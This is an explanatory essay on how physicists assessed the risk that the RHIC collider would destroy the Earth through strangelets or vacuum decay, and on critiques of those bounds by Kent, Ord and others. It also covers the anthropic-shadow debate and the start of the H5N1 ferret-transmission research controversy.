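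The second scenario comes from the idea that empty space can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or solid. If our vacuum is not the most stable one, a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The committee admitted that theory alone could not give a compelling limit on this risk, so it turned to cosmic rays, which sometimes collide with one another. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable with RHIC's had already happened close enough for their effects to have reached us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over its planned ten years. Dividing RHIC's total by the number of cosmic-ray collisions gives a chance of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶ that RHIC would change the vacuum.

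A limit of this kind is an empirical bound, an upper limit on a risk inferred from the absence of something people would have seen if the risk were larger. The figure of 10⁴⁷ is for iron, which is much more common in cosmic rays than gold. Counting only nuclei as heavy as gold weakens the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Critics later took up a flaw in this reasoning, which is that nobody would have been alive to observe a disaster if one had happened.

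### Four conditions for a dangerous strangelet

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays into the lighter ones. In densely packed matter, however, strange quarks can lower the total energy. Two quarks of the same kind cannot occupy the same state, so as more are packed in, they must fill states of higher and higher energy. Strange quarks have their own low-energy states to fill, and the resulting reduction in energy may outweigh their extra mass. Edward Witten suggested in 1984 that matter with roughly equal numbers of the three kinds might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary matter would still last, because a nucleus could turn into a strangelet only if many of its quarks became strange at the same time.

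The dangerous kind of strangelet would have a negative electric charge. It would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, then capture electrons until it was negative again and attract the next nucleus. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), a separate study by physicists working at CERN, the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram. It might eventually reduce the whole planet to a ball about 100 metres in radius. Jaffe and colleagues knew of nothing that would stop the growth once it started, but they argued that it could not start, because four conditions would all have to hold.

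1. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star. Nobody has found any, although astronomers have looked for unusual stars and experimenters for abnormally heavy atoms. Rough calculations make strange matter stable only if one of the numbers that describe how quarks are confined is lower than physicists usually assume. The committee called stability "unlikely, but not impossible".

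2. Small lumps would have to last, since a collision could make only small ones. A small lump has a large surface for its size, and surface costs energy, which is why light nuclei are less stable than iron. The committee did not expect strangelets with fewer than about 10 to 30 times the mass of a proton to be stable. Crude models of larger ones allowed for some that might survive briefly, but not for long enough to be dangerous.

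3. The stable form would have to be negative. Equal numbers of the three quarks would give no charge at all. Because strange quarks are heavier, there should be slightly fewer of them, which leaves the lump positive. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and behave like an odd atom. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also tend to push the lump apart.

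4. RHIC would have to be able to make one. Strangelets should break as easily as nuclei do, and RHIC's collisions are extremely violent. The chance of making one falls steeply as its mass rises, and a negative one is harder to make because it needs more strange quarks. The committee thought lower-energy machines more likely to produce strangelets, and searches at two of those, at Brookhaven and CERN, had found none.

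The committee argued that a disaster would require several independent arguments to be wrong at once. The arguments are not fully independent, because the first three rely on the same rough models of quark matter. One link between them is reassuring, however, because whatever makes a strangelet negatively charged also makes it less likely to hold together. A growing strangelet might also get stuck at a size where its stable form was positively charged, but the committee did not use this as an argument for safety because nobody could model it accurately. It also checked Wagner's suggestion that even a positively charged strangelet might grow by fusing with light atoms, and calculated a rate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ per second for a typical case.

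Wilczek had called the production of small strangelets a respectable possibility, but a few months later a committee that included him described even small ones as "impossibly difficult to produce at RHIC". Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, took this as a sign that expert opinion was unsettled. In his earlier remark, Wilczek had presumably meant the harmless, positively charged kind, but the fourth argument, which the committee found especially strong, applies to both kinds.

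### The Moon as a detector

The committee also looked for natural experiments on strangelets. The Moon has no atmosphere, and its soil contains iron. Iron nuclei from space hit iron nuclei on its surface about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second with at least the energy used in Brookhaven's older accelerator. The Moon has not turned into strange matter despite about 10²⁸ of these collisions over five billion years, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ collisions at RHIC.

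This comparison is too favourable to RHIC for two reasons. First, only about 2 × 10²² of the 10²⁸ collisions had as much energy as RHIC's. Second, a strangelet made on the Moon would probably break up against other nuclei before it stopped, because a fast nucleus hits a stationary one there and the debris keeps moving. At RHIC two nuclei meet at equal speeds, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. The committee allowed for this difference by assuming that a strangelet made on the Moon was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC, which was slightly more pessimistic than the worst result from its preferred model.

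The bound then depends on which collisions count as similar to RHIC's. Each limit in the table is RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions divided by the number in the third column. "Gold" includes all nuclei of roughly gold's weight.

| Collisions counted | Number on the Moon | Number after allowing for break-up | Highest chance of disaster in RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
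| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no limit) |

The committee gave the most weight to the first row because it thought that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. Anyone who wants the closest match to RHIC's conditions has to use the last row, where the Moon's survival gives no assurance of safety.

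### Looking for exploding stars

Dar and colleagues started from a more pessimistic assumption, that a collision makes strangelets only at rest relative to the collision's centre of mass. In that case, every strangelet made on the Moon would move too fast to survive, while every one made at RHIC might be slow enough to survive, and the lunar argument would fail completely. They therefore looked for a natural collider, and found it in cosmic rays that collide head-on in space.

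1. A small fraction of cosmic rays collide nearly head-on with nearly equal energies. A strangelet from such a collision would move slowly enough to survive.
2. They counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead or gold, at RHIC's energy or higher. If p is the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, ten billion years of collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
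3. The gas that forms a star like the Sun once filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so the star would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.
4. A strangelet would convert the star to strange matter and release enough energy to resemble a supernova, the explosion of a dying star. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them a year in this way.
5. Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. They would have noticed if a new kind had added half as many again, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹.
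6. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, or one in 50 million.

They also considered a strangelet that would consume its surroundings slowly, taking up to billions of years. Kent gives their limit for that case as 2 × 10⁻⁶.

From the main result they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this misinterprets the limit. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so if each had a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of producing a dangerous strangelet, it would take 500 million years on average to make one. The limit is therefore compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time.

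### How the bounds fail

The supernova argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that a strangelet made in space survives the millions of years it takes to become part of a star. If strangelets lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before becoming part of a star, those made in space would disappear harmlessly, but one made at RHIC would have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing. In the revised version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this problem and thanked Kent and Wagner, whose letter had helped start the affair, for correspondence about it.

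Early decay does not affect the lunar argument, because a strangelet at rest on the Moon would last as long as one at Brookhaven. But if strangelets emerge only at rest relative to the collision and also decay too soon to reach a star, neither the lunar nor the stellar bound applies.

Kent found in 2000 that the lunar bounds could fail more easily than that. They apply only if iron is a good substitute for gold. If only collisions between two gold nuclei make strangelets in any number, the Moon's survival gives no bound, even under the committee's assumptions about speed. As for stars, Kent noted that a strangelet drifting in space meets mostly hydrogen, and that it might react harmlessly with hydrogen yet grow when it met heavier nuclei on Earth. He also questioned the claim that positive strangelets are always safe. One that reached the Sun could start a runaway reaction there, because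 gravity would overcome the electrical repulsion between nuclei. Someone would first have to send contaminated material to the Sun, and Kent considered the danger small.

Jaffe and colleagues called the assumption about speed bizarre and the one about decay highly contrived. They conceded that with both assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". But they argued that the failure of a bound does not make strangelets more likely, and that the four conditions remained as implausible as before. They considered theory alone enough to exclude a disaster.

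This reply is logically sound, since a loophole in the bounds only removes a check on the theory. But the bounds mattered to the public because they seemed to offer assurance that did not depend on theorists' judgment. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson of Harvard, who accepted that RHIC was safe, wrote in *Nature* that repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough to calm fears of a total disaster. The committee never put a number on its confidence in the theory. Kent observed that scientists routinely ignore a hypothesis with a one per cent chance of being right, but that here even a one-in-a-million chance of error would be alarming.

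### 120 expected deaths

In the other paper, the critical look at risk assessments, Kent sets the theory aside and considers whether the bounds alone would have justified switching on the machine. Kent suggests judging a bound by asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were exactly that large. A chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ multiplied by six billion people, roughly the world population at the time, is 120 expected deaths. The weakest usable lunar bound, 10⁻⁵, gives 60,000, and the strongest, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, gives about an eighth of a death. These figures are upper limits, not predictions, and Kent stresses that the risk is zero if current theory is correct.

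Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. People do ignore risks of about this size in their own lives, such as an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Kent defended the multiplication with two standard principles of risk analysis: a disaster that kills many people is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, and a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average. It follows that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. This is a strong argument against the claim that the bound alone shows the experiment to be safe, but it doesn't affect the committee's case from theory.

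Kent derived his limit from an existing safety standard. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million per year. Accidents of this type would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five deaths as his example, which gives five millionths of an expected death per year. Dividing this by the world's six billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year on the chance of killing everyone, and he argued that an acceptable risk should be well below this. The supernova bound is equivalent to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about two million times Kent's limit.

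The limit falls much further if future people count. Kent assumed a population of ten billion for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, and lifespans of a hundred years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the number at stake today, and the limit drops to 10⁻²² a year. He acknowledged that counting future people is controversial, partly because it is unclear who suffers the loss if they never exist.

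Critics replied that Kent had left out the benefits of the research. He partly agreed, since a discovery in physics might one day save many lives. But anyone who defends RHIC this way has accepted that the risk might be worth taking, which is different from calling it negligible.

Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN instead discussed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk would be acceptable if it were smaller than the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, perhaps 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ a year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by saying that many more die of natural causes. As he states it, the test requires a risk below about 10⁻⁹ a year, and the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ does not meet it.

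The vacuum scenario suggests that Kent's limits would not stop research altogether, although others thought they would. The bound on its probability, 2 × 10⁻²⁶ over ten years, is below even his stricter limit. The strangelet bounds were weaker because there are fewer comparable natural collisions that anyone can check. Kent believed that further theoretical work, perhaps followed by small test runs before the full experiment, could almost certainly have improved them a great deal.

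### The second version

The first version of the review, released in the autumn of 1999, gave lunar bounds ten times weaker than those in the table. The second and third were about 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. The committee wrote that these cases left "a comfortable margin of error", although the second bound allowed a chance of up to one in 10,000 of destroying the Earth. It also put the result from Dar and his colleagues at "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC", but at the value it treated as safe, the collider would make one dangerous strangelet on average.

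In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how four able physicists had made this mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, then by the committee's figures at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets would have formed on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster, but the question was whether it also ruled out a small chance of one. If the chance at RHIC were one in 10,000, an average of one dangerous strangelet would have formed on the Moon, with a 37 per cent chance that none formed. Its survival is therefore poor evidence against a risk of that size.

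After Kent criticised the first version, the committee refined its calculation, which improved the lunar bounds tenfold, and removed the phrase about a comfortable margin. It added that it had not tried to decide what limit would be acceptable or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. It also acknowledged that pessimistic assumptions could invalidate all the empirical bounds, and said that its case rested on theory.

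Kent considered this an adequate scientific response but found the consequences for public policy troubling. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original arguments, and the press had widely repeated the reassurances drawn from them. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to tell the public that the case had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version. Johnson reported in 2016 that the laboratory had upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

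### Who chose the reviewers

Marburger chose the committee and asked its members "to reduce to a single comprehensive report the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario. The members knew the subject very well. Jaffe had co-written one of the first detailed papers on strange matter, Sandweiss had led the search for strangelets at Brookhaven's older accelerator, and Wilczek had first raised the danger. But all four members received research money from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for Brookhaven.

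In August 1999, before the committee had finished, MIT's student newspaper quoted Jaffe calling the kind of safety question Marburger faced "absurd". He said that ignoring it would damage the laboratory's reputation, while appointing a panel would make people think there must be a problem. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote a book about catastrophic risks, objected that the committee's members had strong reasons to want the experiments to go ahead. Kapusta defended them, saying that to his knowledge the two experimenters had never worked in the same collaboration and the two theorists had never written a paper together before, and that physicists enjoy finding fault with each other's work. This shows that the members were independent of one another, but it doesn't address their interest in the experiments, which was Posner's complaint.

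Kapusta was partly right about physicists finding fault. Dar and colleagues published the loophole in the lunar argument even though their own laboratory planned similar collisions. The Brookhaven committee published the loophole in Dar and colleagues' argument. Kent, who had financial support from CERN, made the criticism that led to the second version. But nobody had assigned any of them to look for errors, and the revision came after newspapers had reported the good news. In 2000 the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero proposed that Brookhaven appoint two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and the other to make a genuine effort to prove the experiments dangerous. Kent made a similar proposal that year and wrote his own paper as if he were on the second team.

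The committee saw no reason to delay the collider, and RHIC began operating in 2000. If the committee had advised a delay, the laboratory and the Department of Energy would still have made the decision. Johnson found that American law lets agencies judge whether the risks of their own experiments are acceptable. Opponents went to court but did not stop the collider.

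## How likely a safety argument is to be wrong

The Brookhaven committee based its case on theory but never estimated how likely its own reasoning was to be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposed a way to account for argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind a risk estimate is flawed in its theory, model or calculation. When experts report a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, that figure assumes their argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to run the experiment needs an estimate that also includes the chance that the argument is flawed.

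### From one in a billion to one in a million

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The rules of probability then give:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

- P(X) is the chance of catastrophe, all things considered.
- P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure the experts report.
- P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not A) the chance that it is not. They add up to 1.
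- P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Suppose the report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. Even if there is a flaw, we think a catastrophe is very unlikely, so we put its chance at one in a thousand too. The possibility that the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

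The formula also applies to claims of impossibility. Bethe called ignition of the atmosphere "simply impossible", which makes P(X|A) zero, but P(X) can still be above zero because the argument might be wrong.

Correcting for the chance that a safety argument is wrong matters only when the reported risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Raising a 10 per cent risk to 10.001 per cent makes no practical difference, and an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is too small to worry about. Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher.

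Ord and colleagues estimated the chance that an argument is flawed from how often journals retract papers. A study of biomedical journals found that about 6 in 100,000 papers were retracted, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treated this estimate as a minimum for serious flaws, though they accepted that physics may be less prone to error than medicine. The comparison is loose because unintentional error accounted for only about 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002, and because few biomedical papers get the hostile reading that a report on a possible global catastrophe receives.

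They had no comparable evidence for P(X|not A), and the result depends on that probability just as heavily. In the example, if we lower it from one in a thousand to one in a million, the total falls to about two in a billion, only twice what the experts reported.

### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. A theory is general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. A model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation produces a number from the model. The theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. The probability that the whole argument is sound is the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given that the theory is, and that the calculation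 is correct.

Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as their example of a flawed theory, but the flaw was in his model. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated how long a molten Earth would take to cool to its present state. Ord and colleagues give his answer as 20 to 40 million years, whereas the true age is about 4.5 billion. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter showed in American Scientist (2007) that Kelvin's real mistake was to treat the planet as a rigid solid, and not, as Ord and colleagues say, to leave out the heat from radioactivity, which was unknown in his day. In 1895, before anyone knew that radioactivity gives off heat, his former assistant John Perry pointed out that a fluid interior would keep bringing heat towards the surface, which allowed an age of two or three billion years. The theory of heat was adequate, but Kelvin applied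 it to an incorrect model of the Earth. His estimate of the Sun's age is a better example of a flawed theory. He put it at no more than 100 million years because he knew of no adequate source of energy except gravity, and nobody had yet discovered nuclear fusion.

Their example of a model failure is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. In 1946 physicists at the same laboratory had chosen pessimistic inputs to guard against error in their work on the atmosphere, but this method protects only against wrong numbers, not against a reaction missing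 from the model.

Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of control software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. To estimate how often such errors happen, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong despite having strong reasons to be careful. They thought risk analysts were probably better at arithmetic, though not by many orders of magnitude, and suggested a rate of one error per thousand simple calculations.

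### Thirty steps and a larger collider

Dar and colleagues used a supernova argument to put an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year on the risk from Brookhaven's collider. The argument takes about 30 steps. If each step has only a 10⁻⁴ chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, which Ord and colleagues concluded would far exceed the reported risk.

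That conclusion needs a further step, because 0.3 per cent is the chance of a mistake, not of a disaster. For mistakes to add as much risk as the published bound, the chance of disaster given a mistake would have to be about one in 1.5 million. Some mistakes would hardly change the result, and the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets does not depend on supernovae. Still, few people would be confident that the chance of disaster given a mistake is below one in 1.5 million.

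They then considered the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was preparing to start in 2008. Most of the public concern was about black holes. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so they set an acceptable number of expected deaths and worked backwards:

1. Call the acceptable number L. The chance of disaster must be no more than L divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × L.
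2. The part of the risk that comes from argument failure must also be below this limit. If L is 1,000, then P(X|not A) × P(not A) can be at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.
3. Suppose that only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15 per cent.

They thought it too bold to assume a figure below 0.15 per cent without a substantive argument. With a flaw rate of one in 1,000, which is closer to their own estimate, the figure would have to be below 0.015 per cent. They did not claim that the LHC was dangerous, but they concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word and that specialists from outside physics should help to estimate the missing numbers.

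The disagreement is about who has to supply the argument for P(X|not A). A physicist could say that a mistake in a proof of safety is no evidence of danger, as Jaffe and colleagues had said of the loopholes in their bounds. In most cases where a safety argument is wrong, the Earth would still be safe, because a disaster would also require a black hole or strangelet with very particular properties. This is a good reason to choose a low probability, but it does not establish how low, and at these stakes the difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion determines whether the risk is acceptable.

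### What survivors can infer

Besides citing general error rates, Ord and colleagues pointed to a flaw in the argument that had helped to clear Brookhaven's collider. The reviewers had reasoned that cosmic rays must be harmless because they have been colliding for billions of years and we are still here. But people can only find themselves in a place that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that our existence seems compatible even with a typical region of space being sterilised every 10,000 years, if ours has been extremely lucky.

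They proposed a correction that avoids using our own survival:

1. The other planets have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers see stars more than ten billion years old. Their destruction need not have affected us, so their survival is real evidence against those two scenarios.
2. A change in the vacuum is different, because it spreads at the speed of light. Nobody could see it coming.
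3. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such changes were common, few regions would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier.
4. Comparing the Earth's date with estimates of when habitable planets formed gives an average of at least 1.1 billion years between sterilisations, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The annual risk is therefore at most about 10⁻⁹.
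5. Brookhaven's review suggested that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times more often than an accelerator. That puts the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

By then the collider had been running for five years. The flaw mattered most for the vacuum scenario, where the committee had reported a chance of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Combining the new rate with the committee's count of cosmic-ray collisions raises that limit only about tenfold, so the conclusion still holds by a wide margin despite the flaw.

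In Kent (2005), *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Adrian Kent, who had forced the revision of the Brookhaven review, objected to the correction because a planet cannot be destroyed before it exists. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to last until observers evolve as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the rate. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the date only for the vacuum scenario. His objection has less force there because a change in the vacuum would ruin a region before any planet formed in it. Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000, writing that the Brookhaven figures supported only a factor of ten on sufficiently pessimistic assumptions. He did not accept that a 10⁻¹² chance of destroying the Earth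 was reassuringly small.

A more basic criticism is that there was never a flaw to correct. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) imagines a planet where supervolcanoes sometimes erupt and some eruptions end all life. If half of all periods bring an eruption and life survives one eruption in ten, the survivors will typically find eruptions in only one period in eleven, so their history seems to understate the danger by a factor of 5.5. Thomas accepts this arithmetic but points out that life would be very unlikely to last long on such a planet. Long survival is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out, so the survivors should trust the record.

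Thomas supports this with a Martian who studies the planet's history from a safe distance. She could have found that life there had died out, so she can take its long survival as a sign of low risk without survivorship bias. The inhabitants have the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason for them to conclude anything different. His argument depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and he expects one of his premises to be controversial. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, reaches a similar view by another route. In its analysis, the survivorship argument works only with a very large number of inhabited planets and a particular choice of which observers to count.

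If Thomas is right, Ord and colleagues lose their best example of a flaw in a collider argument. In that case, though, Tegmark and Bostrom published a mistaken correction in *Nature*, and Ord and colleagues relied on it. Either way, capable people published faulty reasoning, which is the general point the example was meant to support.

### Pencils, and the method applied to itself

Ord and colleagues argue that the method does not forbid every act that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. The world therefore seems just as likely to end if we don't drop the pencil, so the two tiny risks balance.

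Defenders of the LHC used a similar comparison. One of them, Engelen, told *The New Yorker* that quantum mechanics gives a pen some probability of falling through a table. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a law article, calls this a fallacy because critics were worried about a specific process that current theory allowed, not about quantum chance in general. The same remark could be made about a well-established risk, such as cancer from smoking, so it doesn't show that a risk is small.

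Both answers rely on scientists using their theories to separate plausible mechanisms from implausible ones. This hardly matters for a pencil, but for a collider the reliability of those theories is in question.

Ord and colleagues accept that their method also applies to their own argument, which could be wrong, and they calculate what follows. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that their reasoning fails and the reported risk of one in a billion should be taken at face value. If the risk is one in a million in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

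The arithmetic is right, but it also applies to poorly supported claims of danger. If we give a 1 per cent chance of being right to a claim that an experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world, our estimate of the risk becomes at least one in 100,000, however weak the claim. The formula gives no way to decide which doubts deserve 10 per cent, which deserve 1 per cent and which deserve almost nothing.

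### Independent arguments and opposing teams

Ord and colleagues recommend several ways to lower the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Where a theory also predicts smaller, more common accidents, reviewers can check it against the record. Other people should repeat the calculations independently. Reviewers should also look for separate arguments that reach the same conclusion, because a disaster would then require all of them to fail. Ord and colleagues praised a 2008 study of black holes at the LHC, by the physicists Giddings and Mangano, for including further arguments that would hold if earlier ones failed. Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and any danger would already have shown up in the effects of cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars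 shows that they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

Two arguments that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing have a one-in-a-million chance of both failing, but only if they are completely independent. If both rely on the same assumption, and it has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least that high. Kelvin's estimates of the ages of the Earth and the Sun seemed independent and roughly agreed, which probably made him more confident, but both were far too low.

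Calogero (2001) criticised the Brookhaven case in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* A colleague had told him to multiply the small probabilities from the separate arguments about strangelets. He replied that one unexpected feature of how hundreds of quarks behave together could undermine several of the theoretical arguments at once. He also objected to multiplying a theoretical estimate by one from observation. If theory and past draws both suggest a one-half chance of drawing a black ball from a box, the chance is still one half, not a quarter.

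Calogero's own remedy was the pair of opposing teams he had proposed for Brookhaven, a blue team to assess the risk objectively and a red team to argue that the experiment was dangerous. Ord and colleagues adopted the proposal as a defence against unconscious bias. The blue team may answer that the red team's case needs too many far-fetched assumptions, and both teams keep criticising and revising. Calogero thought this would also make it less likely that everyone overlooked a danger. As he understood it, nuclear power stations already went through something similar, with the builders usually organising the blue team and the licensing authority the red one. He wanted the work done before a laboratory had spent so much that cancelling became hard, and said he would be disturbed if spending on risk assessment were less than a few per cent of the cost of the apparatus.

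Ord and colleagues wrote that such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but gave no measurements to support this. A stronger reason to use a red team is that, without one, critics may be reluctant to speak up or may be ignored. Perry found the flaw in Kelvin's argument in 1894, but first raised it in private because he did not want to embarrass the man who had launched his career. Kelvin dismissed him, and Perry published the following year.

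## The H5N1 research moratorium, 2012–2013

In 2011 two research groups reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists study organisms that already kill people, and laboratory workers sometimes catch what they study. Both sides in the dispute that followed accepted that a virus could escape from a laboratory, but they disagreed about how likely that was, whether someone might copy the work to make a weapon, and whether the results were worth either risk. The physicists at Brookhaven could argue only about whether a disaster was possible, because nobody has ever seen a collider cause one.

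### Airborne between ferrets

H5N1 is an influenza virus that circulates in birds. Doctors identified human cases in Asia in 1997. Most people known to have caught it had been in contact with infected birds, and they rarely passed it on. About 60 per cent of known cases were fatal, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) statement included in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). That percentage would be too high if many mild infections went unrecorded. The influenza researcher Peter Palese argued in February 2012 that it was a great overestimate, according to *H5N1*, an online timeline of the affair.

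A flu virus can cause a pandemic only if it spreads easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether H5N1 could acquire that ability. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set out to learn whether it could. Both used ferrets, which virologists generally regard as the best animal for studying human flu. Researchers first isolated a human flu virus in 1933, using ferrets (Doherty and Thomas, 2012, *Dangerous for ferrets*).

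Each group found that relatively few genetic changes allowed infected ferrets to pass the virus to others through the air. Kawaoka's group started with a less virulent virus, which killed none of the animals.

The experiments showed that H5N1 could be changed to spread through the air among ferrets, but not how likely the same changes were in nature. Ferrets resemble people only in some respects, so a virus may spread less well among people than among ferrets, or may kill people even though it spares ferrets.

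### Safety approval without a review of misuse

The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), funded both studies. Its director, Anthony Fauci, later wrote that the scientists had worked "under the safest and most secure conditions". Biosafety reviewers at Fouchier's institution had approved his work, and US agencies inspected facilities that handled the virus. Both groups worked at an enhanced version of biosafety level 3, one step below the highest level.

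These checks assessed whether a laboratory could contain the virus, but did not settle whether anyone should make it or what other people might do with the results. The United States had no general requirement for funding agencies to look for such problems until 29 March 2012, after both groups had finished their experiments. Paul Berg had dropped the last step of his tumour-virus experiment after a colleague telephoned him, but the first wide debate about the H5N1 experiments began with a conference talk about a result.

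In his talk in Malta in September 2011, Fouchier said that a "stupid" experiment had succeeded and that this was "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, an article about the controversy. Journalists then learned that he had submitted a paper with full details to *Science*. Kawaoka had sent his own paper to *Nature*. Fouchier told a reporter that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

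### The board's first advice

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both manuscripts. This independent committee advises the government on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The board examined the papers in October, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

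The members were unanimous, and in January 2012 they published their reasons in *Science*. They feared that the details would help a person, organisation or government make a similar virus, and that the resulting pandemic might be deadlier than the one in 1918. Publishing only the main result would still warn health authorities that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. The members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and described the situation as "another Asilomar-type moment". They admitted that the risk was hard to assess because it depended on what hostile people wanted and were able to do, and they gave no probability.

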